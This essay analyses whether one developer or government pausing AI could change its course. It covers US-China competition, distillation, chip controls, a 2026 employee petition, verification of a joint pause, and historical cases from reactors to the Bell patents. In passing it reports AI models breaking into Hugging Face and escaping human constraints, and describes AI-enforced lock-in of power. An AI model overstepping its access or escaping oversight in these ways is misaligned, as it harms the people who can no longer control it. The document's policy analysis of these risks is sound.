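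There is not much evidence yet that rivals would follow a developer that stopped. Hajdari reported in July that Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 and joined safety talks with Washington, but it had also just founded a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 28 other countries and without the United States, Britain or the European Union. The mood may be changing, since a November essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints.

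Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that China's leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and think that time is on their side. They might want a deal if they came to fear losing control, or if they realised that America's advantage in compute would keep them behind until superintelligence arrived. He thinks the United States is more likely to worry about losing control but, because it is ahead, also more likely to conclude that it can carry on. The side better able to slow the race therefore has less reason to ask for a deal. Similarly, in AI 2027, the American companies that call for regulation of OpenBrain are roughly six months behind it.

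Unlike a company, a government can hold rivals back by controlling the supply of chips. Nvidia designs about 90 per cent of the graphics processors used for AI, according to Hajdari, and a few suppliers make the most advanced parts. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that either country could slow the other through export controls, sabotage of suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. Given OpenBrain's lead, if a chip shortage cut DeepCent's multiplier from 10 to 5, DeepCent would take ten months instead of five to catch up with a halted OpenBrain.

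Chip controls take a long time to slow a country that already has large datacentres, and they don't restrain domestic competitors. They may also provoke the rival country. In AI 2027, Chinese hawks respond to the American lead by urging action against Taiwan, where most American AI chips are made. Kokotajlo thinks the real export controls have probably made cooperation less likely, partly because smuggling leaves even the Chinese government unsure where its chips are. He would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

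### Does slowing America slow China?

In the same interview, Kokotajlo made the bolder argument that the most effective way for the United States to slow Chinese AI may be to slow its own, because so much Chinese progress comes from American progress. Some of it comes from public information, such as the visible success of Anthropic's investment in coding agents. Some comes from leaked secrets, and he assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated the American companies. The rest comes through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs.

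He suggested requiring frontier developers to limit research and training to 20 per cent of their compute, down from perhaps half now, and to spend the rest on serving customers. Inspectors could check this fairly easily, and he guessed that it would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. China might catch up, but "only a little bit". He stressed that he had not worked the idea out in detail.

Some evidence supports the dependence he describes. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Kimi K3, a leading model from the Chinese company Moonshot, often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude and writes noticeably like it. All three frontier American developers and the White House have accused Chinese companies of distillation on a huge scale. Anthropic says Chinese developers are close to American ones because of talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation.

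This evidence does not show how much of the progress is borrowed. Anthropic is a competitor and wants tighter controls. A model might call itself Claude partly because it was trained on a lot of internet text by and about Claude. Distillation is also an ordinary technique. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the big AI companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, and that outside researchers use it too. *America First*, a post in the newsletter mtslive, supports Kokotajlo's general idea but admits that it is speculation without much empirical grounding. It also notes that Chinese developers invented several techniques that American developers now rely on. The post proposes measuring how much of each new foreign model derives from public American models.

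That proportion matters a great deal. Let φ be the share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress, and suppose that China is six months behind, that both countries were moving at the same speed, and that the United States halves its speed. China's speed then falls to 1 − φ ÷ 2 of what it was, and the time it takes to catch up is

12 months ÷ (1 − φ)

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress | China's new speed | Time to catch up |
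|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 12 months |
| 50% | 75% | 2 years |
| 80% | 60% | 5 years |
| 100% | 50% | Never |

The table probably overstates how well Kokotajlo's argument applies to short pauses. A follower six months behind still has six months of American ideas to absorb, so it could continue at nearly full speed for some time after the Americans slowed down. Once it caught up, it would have little left to copy and would depend on its own research. Kokotajlo's argument therefore applies better to a slowdown of years than to a halt of a few months. It suggests that China would find it harder to overtake the United States than to catch up.

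American policy could also weaken the effect. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that the White House accused Moonshot of distillation but continues to support open-weight models in general. If the United States stopped the copying, China would fall further behind, but any progress it still made would be its own, so an American slowdown would reduce it less.

This argument applies mainly to a country's decision to stop. If OpenAI alone stopped, Chinese developers could copy Anthropic and Google instead. A single company's board cannot keep them from having US work to copy, but Congress or the President might be able to.

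### The petition to pace the frontier

Many employees of AI companies think no company can stop alone for long. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warn that AI research may soon accelerate beyond human understanding or control, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They ask the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

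The petition does not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the statement. By one early count, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously absent, which matters if the least cautious developer sets the pace for the others.

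Some critics thought the petition too weak. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by Mowshowitz, called it decent by the standards of 2024 but still "softpedaling". He objected that better security and oversight, two of the petition's reasons for seeking more time, would be useless against a self-improving superintelligence. Others objected to the whole idea. Some saw the beginnings of international tyranny, and some suspected the companies of seeking profit. Axios described the economic obstacle, since roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market was then tied to AI, and the fear that China would take the lead.

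The signatories know the competition better than almost anyone, so their view that a company cannot stop alone deserves weight. But the view is also convenient for a company, because a rule that binds everyone harms each developer much less than stopping by itself, and a developer can use the wait for such a rule as an excuse to do nothing. OpenAI paused on its own within weeks of the petition, which suggests that competitive pressure still leaves room for short pauses. In September, according to Axios, Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed "for much longer".

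Governments can already restrict several companies at once. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures affected access to finished models, but a joint pause would also have to restrict research inside the companies.

### What a joint pause would need

For a joint pause to hold, each side has to know where the other's chips are, what they are used for, and what the other's researchers are working on. Each side also has to detect cheating soon enough to respond.

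MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit the compute used in training, track AI chips, check how their owners use them, and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. According to the draft, these measures would be technically sufficient if countries adopted them at once, but the political will to do so does not exist.

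The limits on research exist because limits on compute weaken over time. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant compute is in large datacentres that governments could declare. Suppose a secret project had the remaining 1 per cent, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given model by two-thirds every year. After a little over four years, the project could train a model that would have needed all the world's AI-relevant compute at the start (3^4.2 ≈ 100). The project would stay far behind if methods stopped improving or if it could not learn of the improvements.

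Sceptics doubt that anyone could check what AI chips are being used for. A country will not accept monitoring equipment that leaks its secrets, and equipment that protects those secrets cannot yet stop a determined government from faking the records or tampering with the hardware. Choussat and Khoja answer that human inspectors could do the checking now. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies, with access to the buildings and permission to read internal messages, work logs, code and records of compute use. They could question employees and use AI to search the files. To find hidden projects, governments would compare chipmakers' sales records with the declared datacentres and look for unexplained electricity use.

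This would give each country a close view of its rival's research. Choussat and Khoja reply that spies can steal most of it anyway, so the agreement would give away less than it seems to. They also point out that American and Soviet inspectors eventually entered each other's bases and counted warheads. That precedent is encouraging about the politics of inspection but less so about the technical task. Inspectors of AI research would have to judge whether an experiment was meant to make a model safer or more capable, which is harder than counting warheads because many experiments do both.

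The companies would also face legal problems. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the petition, mentioned antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. A government-ordered pause would avoid much of that difficulty, and domestic inspectors could begin work before any foreign government agreed to anything.

The progress multiplier determines how quickly inspectors must detect cheating. If a secret project went unnoticed for two months at a multiplier of 25, it would gain 50 months of progress, as much as OpenBrain's lead. At a multiplier of 2, it would gain only four months. An inspection system that takes two months to find a violation might therefore be fast enough before AI has automated most AI research, but far too slow afterwards.

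## Have single institutional decisions redirected technologies before?

No AI developer has stopped for long enough to show what a long pause would do, but governments and scientists have made comparable choices about other technologies. We know what followed those choices, but to tell how much each one mattered, we also have to judge what would have happened under the opposite choice.

### A submarine reactor becomes the standard power station

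In the late 1940s, engineers were considering many kinds of nuclear reactor. One was the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to carry heat away and to slow the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Other designs used heavy water, gas and graphite, or liquid sodium.

The US Navy was the first customer with a pressing need. Hyman Rickover, a naval engineer, wanted a nuclear submarine, but the Navy had neither a formal requirement for one nor a budget. According to CSBA, an American defence think tank, Rickover drafted a letter for the Navy's chief, Chester Nimitz, to sign, stating that the Navy should pursue such a submarine by the mid-1950s. Nimitz signed it on 5 December 1947.

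The letter left the type of reactor open, and Rickover had two types built. The *Nautilus*, with a reactor cooled by pressurised water, sailed in January 1955. The *Seawolf*, with a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, followed two years later. It suffered from leaks, and the Navy replaced its reactor with a water-cooled one.

By then the design had already moved from naval vessels to power plants on land. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design* explains that the fastest way to build a civilian plant was for Rickover's team to adapt a reactor meant for an aircraft carrier. The plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, was running less than four years after site work began. Manufacturers scaled the design up and in the 1960s sold whole power stations to American utilities at fixed prices. France gave up its own gas-cooled design in 1969. Light-water reactors now make up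 more than four-fifths of the world's power reactors.

The economist Robin Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the dominance of light water reactors largely to the US Navy's early adoption and heavy development of the design. By the time other designs, which many specialists considered better, reached the market, utilities and manufacturers already knew how to build and run light water reactors.

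Light water had other advantages, however. It needs enriched uranium, which the United States could produce in large enrichment plants left over from the war. Soviet engineers also developed their own pressurised-water power stations. Light water would therefore probably have been a major design even if Rickover had preferred sodium. But Canada built its power industry on heavy water and exported the design, so other types could survive commercially. The Navy's choice explains light water's near-monopoly better than it explains the design's success, and even the near-monopoly required later choices by manufacturers, utilities and foreign governments.

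### A British report brings the atomic bomb forward

In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out that an atomic bomb might need only a small amount of uranium-235. The British government set up a committee of scientists, code-named MAUD, to look into it. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible and might be ready by the end of 1943 (M.A.U.D. Committee, 1941). One member, Patrick Blackett, thought that date far too optimistic.

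The American uranium programme was going slowly. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that a National Academy of Sciences report of 11 July disappointed Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research. A few days later, Bush and his colleague James Conant received a draft of Britain's MAUD report. The report might have had no effect, because Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the American uranium committee, had locked his copies away.

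Bush strengthened that committee and asked the Academy to look again, partly to verify the British results, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office. By November the new reviewers had reached much the same conclusions, though they expected the bomb to be less effective, take longer and cost more. Atomic Archive's *The British Mission* reports that President Roosevelt then ordered an all-out programme.

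The United States would probably have built a bomb without the MAUD report. Chemists at Berkeley had already discovered plutonium, and the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 would have made funding easier to get. The report probably brought the programme forward by some months.

Those months may have mattered a great deal. The United States dropped the first bomb on Japan on 6 August 1945 and planned to invade on 1 November, so a three-month delay would have put the first bomb after the planned start of the invasion. D, the difference a decision makes to the probability of an outcome, was therefore close to zero for an American atomic bomb by 1950, but could have been large for the use of such a bomb in the Second World War.

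### Truman overrules his scientists

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists and politicians wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, which might be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, what to do.

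None of the eight General Advisory Committee members present supported the crash programme, even though the committee's report put the chance of producing the weapon within five years at better than even (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Six wanted an unconditional commitment not to develop it. They argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs was enough to retaliate against a Soviet Super. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test even without inspectors.

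The five commissioners split three to two against developing the hydrogen bomb at that time. In the Atomic Energy Commission's (1949) memorandum to President Truman, Gordon Dean, one of the two who favoured going ahead if talks with Moscow failed, warned that renouncing the bomb could give the Soviet Union a monopoly. Henry Smyth, who opposed development, pointed out that a refusal would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

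Truman sided with the minority. On 31 January 1950 he met three senior advisers for about seven minutes and asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. They said yes. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, he announced that work would continue on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

Truman's order was to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was technically feasible, not to build one. His letter to the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, left the agency to settle the scale and pace of the work with the Department of Defense. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a review of American strategy that Truman ordered on the same day, quotes advice to consider whether even a feasibility programme would prejudge more fundamental decisions, which it probably did. In a later memorandum, *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, the acting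 defence secretary, William Foster, recalled that Truman had also ordered simultaneous work on the means of delivering the bomb.

When Truman gave the order, nobody knew how to make a Super work. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951, and the United States tested it in November 1952. The Soviet Union exploded a smaller bomb that was partly thermonuclear in August 1953 and a true superbomb in November 1955.

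In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had followed the scientists' advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have carried on regardless. Its 1953 test would then have set off an American crash programme with better computers and more knowledge to draw on.

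| | First American superbomb test | First Soviet superbomb test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | November 1955 |

In the more probable alternative, the Soviet test comes later because Soviet scientists haven't seen an American superbomb explode and don't know that a better design exists. York thought the United States would have been safe even in the worst case, because it had plenty of atomic bombs, including a very powerful one tested in 1952, and the Soviets would have needed several years to get from a first test to a large stock of weapons.

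York may have overestimated how much Soviet scientists depended on the American test. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Later Soviet accounts also deny that the scientists learned the design from the fallout. If they are right, the worst case was more likely.

Both of York's alternatives end with two countries armed with superbombs by 1958. York also saw a chance, much less than even, that restraint would have delayed the invention until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power and could agree to limit it. If that chance was 10 per cent, and Truman's order removed it completely, D for a world without superbombs was 0.10. York thought even a small chance of such a large benefit made restraint worth the modest military risk.

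### Stopping while others went on

In 1971 Congress ended the American programme to build a supersonic airliner, even though President Nixon supported it and foreign competitors were already flying. Boeing was building two prototypes, mostly with public money. The Senate voted 51–46 against further funding on 24 March, a few days after a similarly close vote in the House. If three senators had changed sides, the Senate's decision would have been reversed.

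The decision soon became hard to undo. In May the House voted to revive the project, but Boeing estimated that restarting would cost hundreds of millions of dollars more, and the Senate refused.

Britain and France continued with Concorde. Their 1962 treaty had no withdrawal clause, which helped prevent a new British government from cancelling the project in 1964. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only the two countries' national airlines bought it, and only fourteen entered commercial service. Fuel had become expensive, and many countries banned supersonic flight over land because of the noise. The Soviet supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, carried passengers for less than a year.

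Concorde's history suggests that if Congress had voted the other way, Boeing's supersonic airliner would have flown, lost money and needed more subsidies. The vote ended the project but probably made little difference to how people travelled in 2000. Europe gained little from it, because there was hardly any market for supersonic airliners.

Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons is a harder case, because the Soviet Union gained a real weapon. On 25 November 1969, after a review by the government's security agencies, Nixon renounced their use and limited American research to defence. Military commanders wanted to keep more of the programme, but the defence secretary and most of the other agencies favoured ending it. The weapons were unreliable on a battlefield, the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and a cheap method of mass killing would most help poorer enemies.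 The decision was much less closely contested than the vote in Congress on the airliner.

The United States destroyed its stocks of biological weapons, and in 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them. The Soviet Union signed too, then secretly enlarged its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspectors to detect the programme. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992.

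Nixon's 1969 decision ended the American germ warfare programme for good and made possible a treaty that most countries have joined. It did not end preparations for germ warfare everywhere, since the Soviet programme was already decades old and would probably have gone on whatever he decided. The decision survived Soviet cheating partly because the United States did not discover its full extent for years, and partly because American security never depended on having the same weapon. Had American leaders believed that whoever had more anthrax would win a war, they would have found it much harder not to restart the programme.

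### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could cut pieces of DNA from one organism and insert them into another. Some feared they would create a dangerous germ by accident. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put genes from cancer-causing viruses into bacteria.

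The committee had no legal authority, but as far as anyone knows, scientists complied with its moratorium. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed almost unanimously to replace the moratorium with safety rules. Experiments that seemed riskier required more secure laboratories, and scientists were still to avoid the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of the research, turned the proposals into conditions for its grants. It relaxed them within a few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

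The moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months and covered only part of the field. Few laboratories could do the experiments, their leaders knew one another, and most depended on the same funders. Waiting also did little commercial harm, because there was no biotechnology industry yet. Genentech, the first company built on the technique, opened in 1976.

Without the moratorium, scientists would probably have done the postponed experiments some months earlier, and universities or governments would have introduced safety rules eventually. The letter's main effect was to get rules written before the work became widespread. How much harm this prevented is unclear, because the absence of accidents could mean either that the rules worked or that the danger was small from the beginning.

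### A settlement that freed 7,820 patents

Most of these judgments about what would otherwise have happened are informed guesses. A 1956 settlement between the American government and the telephone company AT&T allows a better test, because it affected thousands of inventions but not other, similar ones.

AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, dominated American telephone service and made nearly all of the equipment. The government sued in 1949 to break up the system. The Department of Defense, which relied on the company's research arm, Bell Labs, lobbied against the breakup. Under the consent decree that settled the case, Bell kept its factories but had to license its existing patents for free and stay out of other industries. The decree covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of all US patents then in force.

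In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2017), Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues measured the effect by counting how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. They compared each Bell patent from before the lawsuit with patents from the same year and technical field that had been cited equally often before the lawsuit. The comparison covered 4,533 Bell patents and 70,180 others. The two groups were cited at almost the same rate until 1954, which suggests that they would have stayed close without the decree.

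In the five years from 1955, Bell's patents received 17 per cent more citations from other companies than expected from the comparison. The increase was 32 per cent for citations from start-ups and individual inventors, but only about 6 per cent for those from large, old companies. The gap closed around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired.

Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in innovation in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Anyone could now use Bell's telephone patents, but Bell's operating companies were still the main buyers of telephone equipment, and they bought from Bell's own factory. In other industries, a small firm that used a Bell patent could find customers. The peer-reviewed version of their paper, published in 2020, also reports a lasting rise in innovation outside telecommunications and none within it.

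Citations only roughly indicate that one invention builds on another, and patent examiners add some of them. But the comparison is much stronger evidence than a story about one invention. It also gives a realistic idea of how large the effect of a single decision can be, since one of the most important antitrust settlements in American history increased the number of inventions that built on a famous laboratory's work by about a sixth.

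The study also shows that a decision can be hard to date. The extra citations began a year before the decree because Bell had offered to license its patents in 1954. Investors had apparently worked out the result before the two sides signed in January 1956. AT&T's share price rose sharply in March 1954, when the attorney general discussed a settlement with the company, and showed no lasting change at the signing.

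### What happens when a leader dies by chance

Economists have tested whether it matters who is in charge by a different method, studying what happens after leaders die suddenly. A country that changes leaders during a crisis may recover for reasons unrelated to the new leader, but a fatal heart attack or plane crash usually has nothing to do with the state of the economy.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter*, studied 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents between 1945 and 2000. They compared growth in the years before each death with growth in the years after it. Their main test can be written as

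J = average of [(growth after − growth before)² ÷ (2σ² ÷ T)]

Here T is the number of years in each period, and σ² is the usual variance of yearly growth in that country. If leaders make no difference, J should be about 1. It rises above 1 if growth changes more when a leader dies than it would by chance.

The result was clearly above 1. Jones and Olken estimate that a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changes annual growth by 1.5 percentage points. If sustained for ten years, that difference would make an economy about 16 per cent larger (1.015^10 ≈ 1.16).

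The effect came from autocracies, and it was strongest where no parties or legislature could contest the ruler's decisions. The deaths of democratic leaders made no measurable difference, but this finding is less certain because the sample included only 22. Leaders clearly affected monetary policy, but the evidence on trade and public spending was ambiguous.

Even a real effect of this size is almost impossible to see in a single country. If yearly growth normally varies with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, chance alone typically changes average growth by 3.2 points from one five-year period to the next. If successive leaders also differ in quality by the amount Jones and Olken estimate, the typical change is 3.8 points. One ruler's career is too little data to detect that difference, which is a reason to be careful with the six cases above.

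The same two economists studied assassinations in *Hit or Miss?* (2009). They compared successful attempts on leaders with failed ones, because whether an attempt succeeds is partly luck. They found 298 attempts between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after a failed attempt on one. Assassinations of democratic leaders had no such effect.

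Both studies are about countries, not technologies, and a leader in office makes thousands of decisions. Still, the studies suggest that individuals have the most influence where few others can overrule them. Truman had that freedom in 1950, when he could set aside the advice of eight scientists and three commissioners. But he could not control his rivals in Moscow, who limited what his choice could achieve.

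### Would somebody else have invented it?

In a 1922 paper on whether inventions are inevitable, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, among them calculus, natural selection and the telephone. They argued that inventions depend on the knowledge and tools a society already has. Once those are in place, several able people are likely to reach the same result, so losing any one of them makes little difference.

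Robert Merton, another sociologist, took the argument further in 1961. Of the 264 multiple discoveries he and Elinor Barber studied, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 34 had more. Merton thought such cases were the rule, because many discoveries that seem to have one author turn out to have others, and many scientists drop a project when they learn that somebody has beaten them to it.

The hydrogen bomb fits this pattern if the Soviet accounts are correct. Teller and Ulam found the working design in 1951, and Sakharov and his colleagues found much the same idea three years later. A government that had forbidden its scientists to look for the design would have delayed it but could not have stopped others from finding it.

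The lists do not show that every discovery is inevitable. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price pointed out in 1963 that chance would produce a similar pattern. He imagined a thousand blindfolded people, each reaching for one of a thousand apples at random. The expected number of apples that exactly k people reach for is

1,000 × e^(−1) ÷ k!

where k! means 1 × 2 × … × k, and 0! is 1.

| People reaching for the same apple | Expected number of apples |
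|---|---|
| None | 368 |
| One | 368 |
| Two | 184 |
| Three | 61 |
| Four or more | 19 |

About three times as many apples have two people reaching for them as have three, which is close to the ratio in Merton's list. But nobody reaches for more than a third of the apples, and only one person reaches for 58 per cent of the rest. If discoveries work like this, one person's absence could have delayed many ideas, perhaps for a long time, even though lists of multiples are long. People who found nothing could try again, so the model is little guide to how long the delay would be.

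The argument from multiple discovery is also limited because Ogburn, Thomas and Merton collected ideas that several people had independently, whereas institutions usually decide what to build, buy or permit. Scientists in several countries understood how to make light-water, gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors, but which type dominated depended on who paid for development. Multiple discovery is therefore stronger evidence that an institution cannot keep an idea from being discovered than that it cannot influence how people use it.

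### The decisions that nobody remembers

Historical examples give a biased picture of how often institutional decisions redirect technologies, because people write about successful attempts more often than failed ones. Suppose institutions make 1,000 attempts to redirect a technology and 50 succeed. If historians write about 80 per cent of the successes and 4 per cent of the failures, readers will find 40 successes and 38 failures. Attempts will seem to succeed about half the time, when the true rate is 5 per cent.

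Japan's Fifth Generation computer project was one of the attempts to redirect a technology that failed. In 1982 the trade ministry began a ten-year programme to build a new kind of computer, based on logical reasoning, for artificial intelligence. The programme alarmed American and British officials enough that they started their own. It produced working machines, but ordinary computers improved faster.

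The bias can also run the other way, because a decision that successfully prevents something may leave nothing for historians to notice. If a government quietly turned down a proposal for a terrible weapon in 1955 and no other country thought of it, historians would have little reason to study the decision. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons is famous partly because the weapons already existed and the Soviet Union kept making them.

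All six cases in this section are well known, so they show what kinds of result are possible but not how common each kind is. The studies of Bell's patents and of leaders' deaths are less affected by this problem because the researchers counted every case that met a rule they had fixed in advance, whatever followed. But researchers chose to study the Bell decree because it was already thought important.

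### What the lasting changes had in common

The clearest lasting changes of direction came from the Navy's adoption of light-water reactors and the freeing of Bell's patents outside telecommunications. Both decisions gave other people something they wanted to use. Manufacturers could sell a reactor that somebody else had paid to develop, and small electronics firms could use Bell's inventions for free, so nobody had to force them to continue. Freeing the telephone patents had no such effect, because Bell still controlled the buyers.

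Both decisions also came early in an industry's development. Utilities had not yet committed to another reactor design, and many of the firms that would use Bell's patents did not yet exist. Berg's committee had the same advantage when it asked for a moratorium before there was a biotechnology industry to oppose it. By contrast, the hydrogen bomb's opponents were asking the United States to hold back while the Soviet Union was free to continue.

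Decisions to abandon a technology lasted when the country lost little by stopping. Congress could abandon the supersonic airliner because Concorde was not a commercial threat, and Nixon could give up biological weapons because he had nuclear ones. Foreign governments continued both kinds of work, but that gave the United States no strong reason to resume.

A close vote or a tense meeting does not reliably show how much a decision will change. The Senate's vote on the airliner was close and probably had little effect on air travel. The Bell decree looked like a failure to many people at the time, and a congressional committee called it "devoid of merit" in 1959 because it had left Bell's monopoly intact. But its largest effects were in industries outside the lawsuit. Rickover wanted a reactor that would fit in a submarine. The decree and Rickover's decision both redirected a technology, but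 the people who made them had neither predicted nor chosen where it would go.

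## Which decisions last, and which only change the timing?

The US Navy's choice of light-water reactors still shapes the nuclear industry, whereas the MAUD report probably brought the American atomic bomb forward by only months. A decision to pause AI could likewise change how a takeoff ends or only when it happens, depending on whether the decision's effects reinforce themselves and what people do with the extra time.

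### Pólya's urn

George Pólya's urn model shows how an early accident can have permanent effects. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Each red draw makes the next red draw more likely. The share of red balls swings widely at first and then settles. At the start, every final share between almost none and almost all is equally likely.

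If the urn holds n balls and r of them are red, the expected final share of red is r ÷ n. A red draw raises this to (r + 1) ÷ (n + 1), and a black draw lowers it to r ÷ (n + 1). The difference that the next draw makes is therefore

(r + 1) ÷ (n + 1) − r ÷ (n + 1) = 1 ÷ (n + 1)

The first draw changes the expected final share of a color by about 33 percentage points if the urn starts with two balls, and by about one percentage point if it starts with 100. In a million coin tosses, the first toss changes the final share of heads by only a millionth, because it doesn't affect the others.

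But even the first draw from the urn doesn't determine the result. Red ends up in the majority 75 per cent of the time if that draw is red and 25 per cent of the time if it is black, so D is 0.50. Once the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, D for the next draw is only 0.08.

### Two technologies compete for users

A technology can behave like the urn when each new user makes it more attractive to the next. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, gives the example of railway gauges. A gauge is worth more to a railway if connecting lines use it too.

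*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a market in which two technologies both improve as more people adopt them. Half of the users naturally prefer one technology and half prefer the other, and they arrive in random order. Eventually one technology gets so far ahead that every newcomer from then on chooses it, including those who would naturally prefer the other.

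Suppose that users give up their natural preference once the other technology has ten more users than their own. If A is ahead by d users, then

P(A wins) = (10 + d) ÷ 20

A user who picks A instead of B changes d by 2, so D is 0.10 for every user from the first to the one who completes the lock-in. When A is nine ahead, one more user choosing A makes its victory certain, but if that user had chosen B, A would still have had a 90 per cent chance of winning. Lock-in takes a hundred users on average, and users who arrive after it have no influence.

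A decision doesn't matter more just because it comes last. An observer would probably remember the last of those hundred users as the one who decided the outcome, and people could make the same mistake about a committee that meets just before an AI takeoff becomes irreversible. A late vote might still matter more than an early one, because some steps are much larger than others.

Arthur concluded that the winning technology isn't necessarily the better one, that no one can predict the winner from ordinary knowledge of supply and demand, and that standard taxes and subsidies can't easily reverse the result.

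### Do bad standards really last?

The best-known example of a bad standard is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. This kept out the layout August Dvorak introduced in the 1930s, which was faster according to US Navy tests.

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) replied that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. It found serious flaws in the Navy's 1944 study, which Dvorak himself had apparently helped to oversee. According to *Dvorak keyboard layout*, Earle Strong ran a more careful test in 1956, when the American government was considering whether to retrain its typists. He first taught a group of typists the Dvorak layout, and they needed 100 hours of training to regain their old speed. He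 then gave them further training while an equally able group trained on QWERTY, and the Dvorak typists showed no advantage.

According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, Dvorak's supporters still accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of having an ulterior motive and of leaving out important facts about Strong.

Both sides agree that QWERTY lasted but disagree about whether it left anyone worse off. This matters for AI because the worse a standard is for its users, the more reason they have to abandon it. People might put up with a slightly inferior keyboard for a century, but probably not with one that halved their typing speed. If a decision about AI had terrible results, habit and compatibility alone would be unlikely to preserve them, but those results would last if the people or AIs who benefited could stop everyone else from changing course.

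### Lock-in by those in power

William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) adopts a definition on which lock-in occurs at a given time if the long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. Society can keep changing after lock-in. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, for example, its government might later change completely, but which country had won could still make a lasting difference.

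Past rulers could not control the future for long because they died, their successors had different values, and new technologies or foreign enemies disrupted their plans. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove all of these limits. A dominant government could train an AI to enforce a constitution, put it in command of the police and military robots, and store copies of it in many places. The government could then check later versions against the first one to make sure they had not drifted from the original purpose.

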